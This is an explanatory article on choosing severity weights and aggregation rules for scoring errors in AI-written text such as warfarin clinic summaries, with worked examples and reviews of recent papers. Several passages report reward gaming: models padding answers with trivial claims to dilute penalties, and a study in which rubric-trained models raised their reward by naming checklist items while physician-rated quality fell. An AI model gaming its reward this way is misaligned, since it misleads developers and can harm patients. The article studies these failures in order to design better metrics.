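Researchers can estimate the weights from experts' ratings instead of choosing them. Experts rate whole texts, and the researchers count the errors at each severity level and use regression to estimate how much an error of each level lowers the rating. If an extra major error lowers the rating by 10 points on average and an extra minor error lowers it by 2, the fitted weights have a ratio of 5 to 1.

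RadCliQ, a metric for computer-written chest X-ray reports, also gets its weights from regression. It combines several automatic measures of how closely a generated report matches a radiologist's report, and researchers fitted the combination to the number of errors that radiologists found. The weights therefore show which similarity measures predict radiologists' error counts, but they don't directly measure how serious a missed fracture or a wrong measurement is.

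Fitting weights for severity levels would require varied data. Across the ten sets of English-to-German translations that Freitag and colleagues compared, the average penalties for major and minor errors rise almost together (correlation about 0.95), so it would be hard to tell from translators' overall ratings of those sets which kind of error had lowered them. In the other language pair, the average minor penalty ranges only from 0.74 to 0.82, so there is almost no variation from which to estimate its effect. Individual passages vary more than averages and would give a better estimate. The weight for critical errors, which is the largest, would be the hardest to estimate because a well-functioning system makes the fewest errors of this kind.

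Fitted weights also reflect what the raters overlook. If the experts read quickly and miss tenfold dosing errors, the regression will give those errors almost no weight.

### Estimating the harm

The confidence threshold suggests a more principled way to choose the weights. If a true claim has benefit b and a false one does harm h, a claim is worth stating when p is greater than h/(b + h). This is the same threshold as before, with w equal to h/b. A weight of 25 would then mean that a false claim does 25 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

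Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect likely harm in the real world, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For example, suppose correcting a trivial mistake takes a clinic one minute of staff time, and the clinic considers a patient taking the wrong dose as bad as losing 500 minutes. If a pharmacist catches 95% of wrong doses, the expected loss from such an error is 25 minutes. Without the pharmacist, it is 500. The error has the same severity level in both cases, because the level assumes that nobody catches it, but the right weight differs by a factor of 20.

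Kalai and colleagues settle for thresholds that are openly stated but somewhat arbitrary, and they acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between larger and smaller errors. That is reasonable for a general test of knowledge, where nobody knows how the answers will be used. A hospital that uses one kind of summary for one group of patients knows much more about how its summaries will be used, so even a rough estimate of harm would be better than a weight borrowed from news translation.

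### Setting the weights by hand

Developers often just choose weights that seem sensible. Hao and colleagues do this after breaking a request into mandatory, important and optional requirements. Their Constraint Score is the total weight of the requirements that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the requirements and multiplied by 10.

Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and a request has two mandatory requirements, one important one and one optional one, for a total weight of 9. An answer that misses one mandatory requirement scores 6.7 out of 10, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a major failure. An answer that misses only the optional requirement scores 8.9. With equal weights, both would score 7.5. The order of the weights is easy to defend, but nothing in the method shows that a mandatory requirement is worth exactly three optional ones, or that 3, 2 and 1 are better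 than 10, 3 and 1.

Because each requirement is simply met or not met, a wrong answer and a missing one can also cost the same.

### When the weight decides the winner

Hand-set weights can also determine which model ranks higher. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the Baichuan-M3 Team's report on its medical language model, introduces HealthBench-Hallu, a test that checks the claims in answers to health questions against medical sources. A refuted claim counts as 1, and a claim with too little or ambiguous evidence counts as 0.5. The weighted hallucination rate is the sum of these values divided by the number of claims.

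A slightly larger share of Baichuan-M3's claims than of GPT-5.2-High's were refuted (2.45% against 2.37%), and a smaller share were uncertain (2.07% against 2.78%). If a refuted claim has weight 1 and an uncertain claim has weight u, the weighted rates are 2.45 + 2.07u for Baichuan-M3 and 2.37 + 2.78u for GPT-5.2-High. They are equal when u is 0.08/0.71, or about 0.11.

| Weight of an uncertain claim | Baichuan-M3 | GPT-5.2-High |
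|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45% | 2.37% |
| 0.11 | 2.68% | 2.68% |
| 0.5 (the test's choice) | 3.49% | 3.76% |
| 1 | 4.52% | 5.15% |

Baichuan-M3 scores better at the test's own weight and at any other weight above 0.11. If the weight equals the fraction of uncertain claims that are false, the weighted rate estimates the share of all claims that are false. A weight of 0.5, for example, is right if half of the uncertain claims are false. Assuming this fraction is the same for both models, Baichuan-M3 has the lower share of false claims if more than about one in nine uncertain claims is false. That seems plausible for medical claims that a search could not confirm, and researchers could test it by having doctors check a sample.

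The lead is still small. At a weight of 0.5, the models differ by fewer than three claims in a thousand, and a slightly stricter or more lenient checker could reverse their order. The comparison between Baichuan-M3 and a version without the training against hallucinations is much more reliable. The training cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, so the trained model scores better whatever the weight. The training reward penalizes the two labels equally.

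The weights of 1 and 0.5 also reflect the quality of the evidence, not how much harm the claim could do. A refuted dose and a refuted date for the discovery of insulin both count as 1. A severity score for medical advice would need to multiply the evidence weight by a weight for potential harm. For example, a critical claim with uncertain evidence could receive half the penalty of a refuted critical claim.

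### Whether severity levels can be added at all

A more basic objection to every scheme that adds up penalties is that severity levels are ranks. Raters who call one error minor and another critical have said which is worse but not by how much, and the sum depends on the size of that difference.

The choice of weights can change which draft scores worse. If minor, major and critical errors count as 1, 2 and 3 points, drafts A and B tie at 3 points each. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, draft A is far worse, and with 1, 1.5 and 2, draft B is worse. All three sets of weights match the raters' ordering, because a critical error always counts more than a major one and a major one more than a minor one. The Davis physicians' scale deducts a fixed amount for every step, so it treats the steps as equally large.

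Basing the weights on costs avoids this objection, because minutes of staff time or amounts of money can be added. If a critical error costs the clinic 25 times as much as a minor one, then 25 is a measurement, however rough, and the sum is an estimate of the total cost. The levels only group errors with similar costs.

This works as long as the harm from one error doesn't depend on the others, which isn't always true. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests, which can reveal that a dose is too high. A summary that gives ten times the correct dose and also leaves out the next blood test may do more harm than the two errors would in separate summaries.

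Some comparisons need only the ranks. If the weights for minor, major and critical errors are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total penalty for a text can also be written as

w₁ × (all errors) + (w₂ − w₁) × (major and critical errors) + (w₃ − w₂) × (critical errors)

All three multipliers are positive if worse errors get larger weights. With any such weights, a text gets the lower penalty if it has fewer errors in total, fewer that are at least major and fewer that are critical. This rule can't rank drafts A and B, because draft A has fewer errors in total but more critical ones. Their order depends on how bad an overdose is compared with a wrong bus number. A developer who reports the break-even weight of 3 along with the score lets readers judge that for themselves.

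## Combining the penalties into one number

Suppose a text contains n claims and k errors, and the errors have penalties w₁ to wₖ. The table shows the scores of the four drafts of the clinic summary under six aggregation rules, with a penalty of 1 point for a minor error and 25 for a critical one.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁ + … + wₖ | 25 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
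| Weighted error density | (w₁ + … + wₖ) / n | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Worst error only | largest of w₁, …, wₖ | 25 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Multiplicative gate | share of correct claims × g₁ × … × gₖ, where g is 0 for a critical error and 1 for any other | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if k = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard limit | rejected if any error is critical, otherwise the weighted sum | rejected | 3 | 0 | rejected |

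High scores are good under the gate and the all-or-nothing rule, and low scores are good under the others.

Draft C comes first under every rule because its missing dose isn't penalized yet. Changing the aggregation rule can't correct for an unrecorded omission. If the missing dose is penalized 5 points, draft C's sum rises to 5 and its density to 1.25, and draft B comes first under the sum, density, worst-error and hard-limit rules. Draft C still comes first under the gate, because a 5-point omission isn't critical. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all four drafts now score zero.

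### What each rule gets wrong

The weighted sum is the usual choice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls it the default in training with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a judge applies to an answer one by one. Its main fault as a measure of quality is that it grows with the length of the text. A hospital letter with 100 claims and four minor errors scores 4, which is worse than draft B's 3, although only 4% of the letter's claims are wrong, compared with 30% of draft B's. Freitag and colleagues' limit of five errors per passage caps the sum, but a sixth major error then doesn't change the score.

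A scorer can also give credit for what is right. *CRIMSON* (2026), a metric for computer-written radiology reports, weights correct findings and errors by clinical importance and offsets the errors against the correct findings. A perfect report scores 1. When the patient has abnormal findings, a report that scores 0 is no more informative than a standard template for a normal scan. Below 0, a radiologist would probably spend more effort correcting the report than editing the template. The score therefore has a practical meaning that a simple total of penalties lacks, but enough correct findings can still cancel out a dangerous error.

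Weighted error density corrects for length, but trivial claims dilute it. In draft D, 20 of them cut the score for the same overdose to a third, and a model can learn to add such padding. The worst-error rule isn't affected by padding, but it doesn't reflect the number of errors. A summary with ten wrong doses scores the same as a summary with one, so correcting nine of the ten doesn't improve the score.

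A gate makes the rest of the score depend on passing a test. *CARE*, a method for training with rubrics that shares its name with the safety check for medical summaries, sets the reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against gaming the score. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train models to be faithful to their sources and good at creative writing. If the judge finds no hallucination, a text earns 1 point plus a reward for its writing. Otherwise it earns no writing reward, and its score is minus the fraction of its length that is hallucinated. This penalty ignores severity. If every claim were equally long, draft A would score −0.10, draft B −0.30 and draft D −0.03, so A and D, which contain the overdose, would beat B, which has the wrong bus.

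A gate also makes a judge's mistakes more harmful. When Yu and colleagues tested their judge on summaries that people had labelled, 19% of the summaries it flagged contained no hallucination. In training, each false alarm would remove a good text's whole writing reward. One small model trained with the gate produced fewer hallucinations in summaries than when trained with a weighted sum of the two rewards, but it produced slightly more in question answering and scored lower on creative writing. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured hallucinations with the same judge that had set the rewards, so the result is weak evidence for either rule.

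The all-or-nothing rule gives drafts A and B the same score, and experiments have given conflicting results on how much that matters in training. The hard limit separates them and still ranks the drafts that pass, which makes it the most sensible of the six rules for choosing among clinic summaries. But it depends heavily on the distinction between major and critical errors, which Freitag and colleagues dropped as too subjective. It also doesn't rank the drafts when they all fail.

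### The case for adding penalties

A sum of penalties measures the total harm from a text if raters can count the errors separately, the harm from each error doesn't depend on the others, and enough small errors are as bad as one large one.

One mistake can be penalized several times if it makes several claims wrong. If draft A also gave the dose as ten 5 mg tablets a day and 350 mg a week, the penalty for one misheard number would be 75 points instead of 25. The total also depends on how finely the software splits the text into claims.

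The training reward in *Baichuan-M3* groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once. This handles paraphrases, but it might not merge three statements with three different numbers. Matching by meaning can also merge too much. *Baichuan-M3* reports that its store of already checked claims sometimes treats two claims with slightly different doses as the same. Grouping errors by cause, as *AgenticFinBench* does, fits the warfarin example better, but the judge then has to work out the cause.

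Decision theory has a precise version of the independence of harms. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, restate a condition from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. With three or more attributes, a sum can represent a person's preferences only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the person's preferences within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others.

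Errors in a text can easily break this condition. Suppose a patient on warfarin has a blood test on Tuesday 12 May. A summary that gives the date as "Wednesday 12 May" or "Tuesday 13 May" has a minor error, because the day and the date conflict and the patient will probably phone the clinic. But "Wednesday 13 May" contains both errors and looks right, so the patient misses a test that could have revealed a dangerous dose. The two minor errors add up to 2 points, when the harm they cause together should score 5.

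Changing the weights can't fix this. For example, a wrong weekday and a wrong bus number might each carry a 1-point penalty. If the date is right, the two errors are equally bad. If the date is also wrong, the wrong weekday is much worse because it hides the wrong date. How the two errors compare therefore depends on the date, which violates the condition. A scorer can still use a sum if it treats the weekday and the date as a single item with its own penalty.

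Even when preferences meet Keeney and Raiffa's condition, rating each attribute separately and adding the ratings can give the wrong answer. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality (from 0.2 to 1) by the square root of its length (up to 50 years) and by a term for spending. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum that represents the same preferences. But if an analyst asks the person for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, while the halfway point in the additive version is about 0.45.

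An analyst who used the natural answers with equal weights would rate 50 years at quality 0.2 the same as 12.5 years at quality 0.6, although the shorter life is worth 50% more by the person's own formula. Adding separate ratings also requires difference independence, the assumption that how much a person values an improvement in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Raters who grade the errors in a summary one at a time make the same assumption, usually without saying so.

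Some scoring rules account for errors that interact. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so two partial failures count as much as one complete failure. The rule applies whether or not the two failures are related, so two unrelated slips in essential facts would trigger it just as a wrong weekday and a wrong date would.

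Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, instead record which criteria depend on which. They reduce the credit for one criterion when the answer probably fails another that it relies on:

adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × r)

Here p is the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion, q is the probability that it meets the prerequisite, and r is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite isn't met. For a strong prerequisite, r is 0.2. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a summary explains when to take warfarin but only 10% sure that the dose is right. The credit for the explanation then falls from 0.90 to about 0.25.

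Lv and colleagues trained each of two models separately with this rule, with a plain sum, and with hard gates that remove all credit when a prerequisite fails. The first model averaged 72.6 across three tests with this rule, 66.4 with the sum, and 64.0 with the hard gates. The second model showed almost the same pattern. Lv and colleagues consider hard gates brittle because judges make mistakes, and the results support this. A score that accounts for dependencies can improve on a sum, but a strict version can do worse.

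The remaining assumption is that enough small errors are as bad as one large one. With the weights of the running example, 25 minor errors count as much as an overdose. That is reasonable for a clinic that pays staff to correct mistakes across thousands of summaries. It makes little sense for a single patient, because no number of wrong bus numbers would cause the fatal bleeding that an overdose can.

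*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined what happens when a model can make up for a serious failure with easy points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, and the reward for each answer was the total weight of the checklist criteria it met. The model's score on a test with similar checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an urgent referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge assigned both scores.

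The reward itself explains much of the fall. When the researchers deleted the most important advice from the untrained model's answers, the reward dropped by only 0.9 points on average. Naming an item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only the aggregation. When an answer earned credit for a group of related criteria only by meeting all of them, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. It reached 36.7 when a judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall grade, a method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation. Changing the weights while still adding the points gave 25.3, no better than the original 26.0.

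The aggregation rule therefore caused part of the damage, although every version stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the criteria seems to help because the model can no longer collect points for one easy criterion at a time. Strictness wasn't the main benefit, since partial credit for a group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3 against 36.8) in the researchers' full method, which also rewrites the groups.

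### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise between two kinds of error. Suppose a model can write a long report in three ways. The cautious version has no hallucinations but omits 10 needed facts. The bold version omits nothing but has 10 hallucinations. The balanced version has 6 of each. If a hallucination costs a points and an omission costs b, the totals are:

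| Version | Hallucinations | Omissions | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 10b |
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 10a |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6a + 6b |

Whatever the weights, one of the extreme versions has a lower total penalty than the balanced version, because the smaller of 10a and 10b is at most their average, 5a + 5b, which is less than 6a + 6b. But neither extreme version is better than the balanced one on both counts, since the cautious version has more omissions and the bold version has more hallucinations. A reader who could tolerate 6 of each but not 10 of either would want the balanced version.

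An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. All three versions meet this definition. On a graph of hallucinations against omissions, a straight line from the cautious version to the bold one passes through the point with 5 of each. Weights can select a compromise only if it lies below that line. With 4 of each, the balanced version would win at equal weights. If every compromise lies above the line, a weighted sum selects only the extremes, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows.

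One solution is to score each version by the larger of its two weighted counts. With equal weights, the extreme versions score 10 and the balanced version scores 6, so this rule picks the balanced version. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends a rule of this type, called Tchebycheff scalarization, for reinforcement learning with several goals. The paper shows that the rule can reach every Pareto optimal policy and that the weights give developers better control over the result.

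They also point out an exception to the weakness of weighted sums. If a model may choose at random between ways of writing, a weighted sum can reach every Pareto optimal result on average. Suppose the cautious version of a report has 10 omissions and no hallucinations, and the bold version has 10 hallucinations and no omissions. A model that writes each version half the time averages 5 hallucinations and 5 omissions, which is better than 6 of each, but every reader still gets a report with 10 errors of one kind. Choosing at random therefore helps a developer who cares only about totals over many texts, but it doesn't help when the harm rises steeply with the number of errors in one text.

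### Limits instead of fixed weights

It may be easier to say how many serious errors are acceptable than to choose a weight for them. In the example of the three reports, a limit of 6 hallucinations rules out the bold version, and the balanced version is then the better choice because it has fewer omissions than the cautious one.

In training, a developer can impose a limit with a multiplier, usually written λ. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt this method to GRPO. For critical errors in clinic summaries, the model would maximize

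reward − λ × (rate of critical errors − limit)

After each batch of texts, the multiplier λ rises if the rate of critical errors is above the limit and falls, to a minimum of zero, if the rate is below it. Suppose the limit is 1% and λ changes by 0.5 for each percentage point of difference. A batch with critical errors in 4% of summaries raises λ by 1.5, and a later batch at 0.5% lowers it by 0.25. λ works like a severity weight, but the developer chooses the acceptable rate and training adjusts the weight to achieve it.

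The limit applies to the average, so a model that meets a 1% limit can still put critical errors in 1,000 of 100,000 summaries. At any given moment, λ is also an ordinary weight, so the method can't favor the balanced report. With an average limit of 6 hallucinations, the best it can do is write the bold version 60% of the time and the cautious version 40%, which averages 6 hallucinations and 4 omissions. A developer who wants every report to stay within the limit has to check each finished draft.

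GRPO causes another problem because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If the developer adds the reward and penalties together first, raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation, which changes the strength of every other part. At the same weight, a part whose values vary three times as much within the group has three times the influence. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardizing each part before applying the multipliers. Models trained with their method stayed within the limits more reliably in a grid game, a driving task and mathematical reasoning, but they didn't test it on hallucinations.

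Criteria with equal weights can also affect the reward unequally because of how the judge uses its scale, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. For example, a judge might give 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for failing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another. The model then gains four times as much from meeting the first. Even a developer who has chosen severity weights carefully should therefore check how much each kind of error changes the reward.

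### Strict priorities

With a limit of zero, λ rises whenever a critical error occurs and never falls. The result approaches a strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering. This ordering ranks texts by their critical errors, uses major errors only to break ties, and uses minor errors to break any ties that remain, so no number of minor errors can outweigh a critical error such as an overdose. Draft C comes first, draft B second, and drafts A and D tie for last.

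Strict priority works poorly when the outcome is uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot asked to fetch coffee by car. Driving always carries some risk of killing a person, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive.

Likewise, as the penalty for a wrong warfarin dose grows without limit, the confidence threshold for stating the dose approaches 100%, so eventually a model with 99.9% confidence would still leave it out. Giving a missing dose the same top priority would encourage guessing again. The developer would still need to set a weight for how much worse a wrong dose is than a missing one.

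It is also hard to train a model to follow strict priorities. Replacing them with very large weights doesn't guarantee that the model maintains the more important objective, as *LPPG-RL* (2025) notes. *SPA* (2025) calls it infeasible to make a language model as harmless as possible before starting on helpfulness, and approximates the ordering with pairs of answers in which one is both more harmless and more helpful.

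*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang and Campos, 2026) trains a separate specialist model for each objective. For each answer the main model writes, the method finds the highest-priority objective on which the answer falls short and uses that objective's specialist to correct it. It also removes any part of the correction that would work against a more important objective. On three mathematics tests, this preserved the most important abilities better than the other methods in the comparison.

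A formula can also fail to reflect its designers' priorities. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to propose scientific ideas, has five primary and four secondary criteria, each worth 1 point. The secondary criteria count only if an idea meets fewer than four primary criteria. As printed, the formula therefore gives 7 points to an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria, but only 5 to an idea that meets all five primary criteria.

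*Baichuan-M3* puts usefulness ahead of factual accuracy early in training. The penalty for false or uncertain claims is almost zero while an answer's score for completing the task is below 0.75, reaches half strength at 0.85 and is close to full strength at 0.95. This is meant to keep the model from becoming too cautious before it has learned to give good medical answers. The schedule is reasonable for training but would be a bad way to grade finished texts, because a poor answer with a dangerous dose would receive almost no penalty for the dose.

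### When only the most severe violation counts

The same model uses a version of the worst-error rule when it learns to interview patients. A judge gives the whole consultation a reward and checks each exchange between patient and model for violations such as repetition or safety risks. Every type of violation has a multiplier between 0 and 1, and a lower one means a harsher penalty. If an exchange contains several violations, only the lowest multiplier applies:

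reward for the exchange = lowest multiplier × reward for the consultation

Baichuan-M3 suggests multipliers of about 0.1 for repetition and 0.9 for stiff phrasing. In a consultation with a reward of 0.8, an exchange with both faults gets 0.08. Fixing only the phrasing leaves the reward at 0.08, while fixing only the repetition raises it to 0.72. Other exchanges in the consultation keep the full 0.8.

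The rule also leads the model to learn to avoid severe faults before minor ones. Training compares each exchange's reward with the average consultation reward for the same case and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those consultation rewards. If the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the repeated question is 3.6 standard deviations below average and the stiff phrasing only 0.4. Once the model is more consistent and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.05, the stiff phrasing is 1.6 standard deviations below average and starts to have a noticeable effect on training.

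Taking only the worst violation avoids counting overlapping faults twice. This suits a short exchange, where one bad question may be repetitive, irrelevant and badly worded, but it suits a clinic summary less well. If draft A also had draft B's three minor errors, its score would stay the same, so training on the score wouldn't teach a model to correct those errors until it had learned to get the dose right.

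## Generating text against the score

A developer can use a severity score to steer a model as it generates text, to choose among several drafts, to edit a finished draft, or to train the model. Each use needs a different kind of score. Choosing among drafts requires only one score per draft, but removing doubtful claims requires a score for every claim, and steering the model mid-sentence requires one for every word.

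### Steering the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decoding is the procedure that picks each token, using the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates. The overdose in draft A comes from a single choice, "50" instead of "5". A decoder that made unsupported numbers less likely at that point could prevent the overdose without changing the rest of the summary.

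Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues tried an early form of this in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021). Their small networks turned tables of facts about people into the opening sentences of Wikipedia biographies. In 62% of the examples, the human-written sentence contained details that weren't in the table, so an ordinary network learned to make up such details. The researchers labelled each word in the training sentences as supported or unsupported by the table, then built a decoder with three branches. The content branch learned from supported words, the hallucination branch from unsupported words, and the fluency branch from both. The user sets how much each branch influences the next word.

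| Content weight | Hallucination weight | Fluency weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 80.37% | 44.96% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 79.00% | 46.40% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 53.92% | 32.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 57.88% | 4.82% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.01% | 1.02% |

Precision here measures how much of the generated wording matches the table or the human-written sentence, and recall measures coverage. The hallucination weight controls the influence of the branch that learned from unsupported words, and is not a penalty. Raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut recall from 44.96% to 4.82%. The researchers chose 0.1, which gave slightly better coverage than 0 for a small loss of precision. The setting with the highest precision in the results table had almost no coverage, so tuning the weights for precision alone would have selected the least useful text.

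With the chosen weights, 1.43% of the generated words were unsupported, compared with 4.20% for a standard network. Deleting the unsupported words from the training sentences reduced the rate to 0.74%, but the network then wrote shorter sentences (12.0 words on average, against 14.6) and had lower recall (42.48%, against 46.40%). In one example, the table lists Wayne Dynes as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, but the network wrote only that he "is a professor".

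These networks were tiny by today's standards, and their weights didn't distinguish a wrong birthplace from a wrong dose. Adding severity would be difficult because the severity of a word can depend on what follows it. "The patient will take 50 mg" is dangerous if the sentence ends "every day" but correct if it ends "over the next ten days".

### Choosing among finished drafts

Scoring the text only after it is finished avoids this problem. If the scorer adds up the penalties and assigns 5 points to the missing dose in draft C, best-of-n picks draft B from the four clinic summaries.

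How much selection helps depends on how many errors the judge misses. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts give the wrong dose and the judge overlooks one in five of these errors. Of every 100 drafts, the judge passes the 90 that are right and 2 that are wrong. A draft picked from those 92 has about a 2.2% chance of containing the wrong dose, down from 10%. Writing 100 drafts instead of 10 barely improves on this, because about the same share of the drafts that pass will be wrong. And if the dose was hard to hear in the recording, every draft may contain the same mistake.

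In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) select among corrections to single claims instead of among whole drafts. They tested the method on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open model, using probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. As the model writes, one probe finds the claims and another estimates the chance that each is false. If the chance is above 70%, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. It writes 32 replies, a majority vote decides between retracting and correcting, and another probe picks the best reply of the winning kind.

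After training with the same probes as the reward, and with best-of-32 selection, the model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. Only part of this came from choosing well:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text lead to fewer errors in the rest of it | 35 |
| The corrections resolve the errors they address | 13 |

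The total reduction was only slightly smaller without best-of-32 selection. Selection made more difference with the untrained model. Using the probes to choose among 256 replies resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations than using Gemma's written grades of its own replies. Scoring 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

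The model didn't achieve this mainly by making fewer claims. The average answer had 59.1 claims with corrections inserted, down 7% from 63.6, and without the corrections the trained model made almost as many claims as the original. However, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to resolve 42% of those. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and measured the results, so any systematic mistakes could have affected both.

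Prasad and colleagues don't use severity, and a single 70% cut-off is too lenient for a drug dose. That cut-off corresponds to a weight of about 0.4, which means that the penalty for a false claim is less than half the reward for a true one. The confidence thresholds for weights of 1, 5 and 25 would put the cut-off at 50%, 17% and 4%. A developer could use a lower cut-off for claims about doses than for claims about bus numbers. This would cause more false alarms, but they should do little damage as long as the model can keep its claim after one.

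### Removing doubtful claims with a guarantee

A hospital may want a guarantee that, for example, at most 10% of the summaries it sends out contain an unsupported claim. Conformal methods can provide one by calibrating a filter on texts that people have checked. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which starts by splitting each text into claims and giving each claim a confidence score. For each checked text, the developer records the highest score of any unsupported claim. A filter must be at least that strict to remove all the unsupported claims from that text.

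Suppose the hospital has 99 checked summaries. The developer sorts the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cut-off. The filter then deletes every claim in a new summary that scores at or below the cut-off, and the chance that an unsupported claim survives is at most 10%. This limit holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then deletes many true claims too. The limit also depends on new summaries resembling the checked ones, so it may not hold for emergency visits if the filter was calibrated on routine check-ups.

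To account for severity in this procedure, the developer can record only the highest-scoring critical error in each summary. The filter then lets more minor errors through while limiting the chance of a critical one. Stricter limits require more checked summaries, at least 99 for a limit of 1% and at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%.

Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss, which could be a severity score, instead of the chance of any error. The aggregation rule then matters. Deleting claims can never increase the sum of the penalties for false claims, so a stricter filter is always at least as safe by that measure. But deleting claims can increase an error rate, as *IntroConformal* (2026) points out. For example, deleting five of draft A's nine correct claims would raise its error rate from 10% to 20%. Penalties for omissions cause the same problem, because deleting a wrong dose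 removes the penalty for the false claim but adds one for the omission.

*IntroConformal*, which filters descriptions of images, deals with this by testing many cut-offs. For each one, it adds a safety margin to the average error rate on the checked descriptions. It uses the most lenient cut-off for which this total stays within the target. Testing many cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the final guarantee is weaker than the 10% error target for each test. On average, up to 17% of the remaining claims could still be false.

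A large severity weight makes such a guarantee harder to obtain. The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average can be from its true value by chance. For a score capped at 25 points, 100 checked summaries and 90% confidence, the margin for a single cut-off is

25 × √(ln 10 / 200) ≈ 2.7 points

Even if none of the 100 summaries contained an error, the hospital could promise only that the average penalty is below 2.7 points, which is close to draft B's penalty of 3. With 10,000 summaries, the margin falls to about 0.27 points. A separate limit on critical errors is more practical to promise than a limit on the average score.

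*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtering claims out of a finished answer often leaves it incomplete or unhelpful, because claims depend on one another. If the filter deletes the warfarin dose but keeps "take it at the same time every day", the patient knows when to take the drug but not how much. Asking a language model to fill the gaps can bring false claims back. The paper instead proposes making the model more likely to write reliable and useful answers in the first place.

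Calibration can also be used to decide which drafts to show a doctor. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), a verifier scores each draft, and the method keeps those that pass a calibrated threshold. The aim is for at least one of them to be correct with a chosen probability. This is useful when a doctor will read the drafts and pick one, but not when a summary goes straight to the patient.

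### From a metric to a reward

Training can make a model write better drafts. The severity weights in today's rewards are largely based on earlier work on automatic metrics, especially for translation. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022) took correct sentences and damaged each with up to five small edits, such as deleting or replacing a phrase. An edit scored −1 if a language model trained to judge implication found that the versions of the sentence before and after it implied each other, and −5 otherwise. The lowest possible total was −25. The penalties of 1 and 5 come from Freitag and colleagues' translation study. Xu and colleagues used the scored sentences to train SEScore, a metric that grades a text by comparing it with a correct one.

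The test measures whether the meaning changed, whether or not the change is harmful. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg scores −5, and so does changing Tuesday to Wednesday. Draft A would therefore score −5 and draft B −15.

*SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) kept the penalties but made the errors more realistic by borrowing phrases from similar sentences. It also changed the severity test, counting a replaced word as a major error if a language model, given a translation of the original sentence, assigned the new word a low probability. The metric correlated better with human ratings than the first version (0.279 against 0.246 on average), but it still treated severity as a change in meaning.

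Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used severity to train the translation model itself. An existing metric, xCOMET, marks the errors in a translation and labels each as minor, major or critical. The researchers gave every token a reward according to its label. In draft A, this would apply the penalty for the overdose to the wrong number, whereas a single reward for the whole text would also make the nine correct claims less likely.

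They compared several sets of rewards for translation from English to French. COMET22, a metric from the same family as xCOMET, measured the quality of the results:

| Rewards | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
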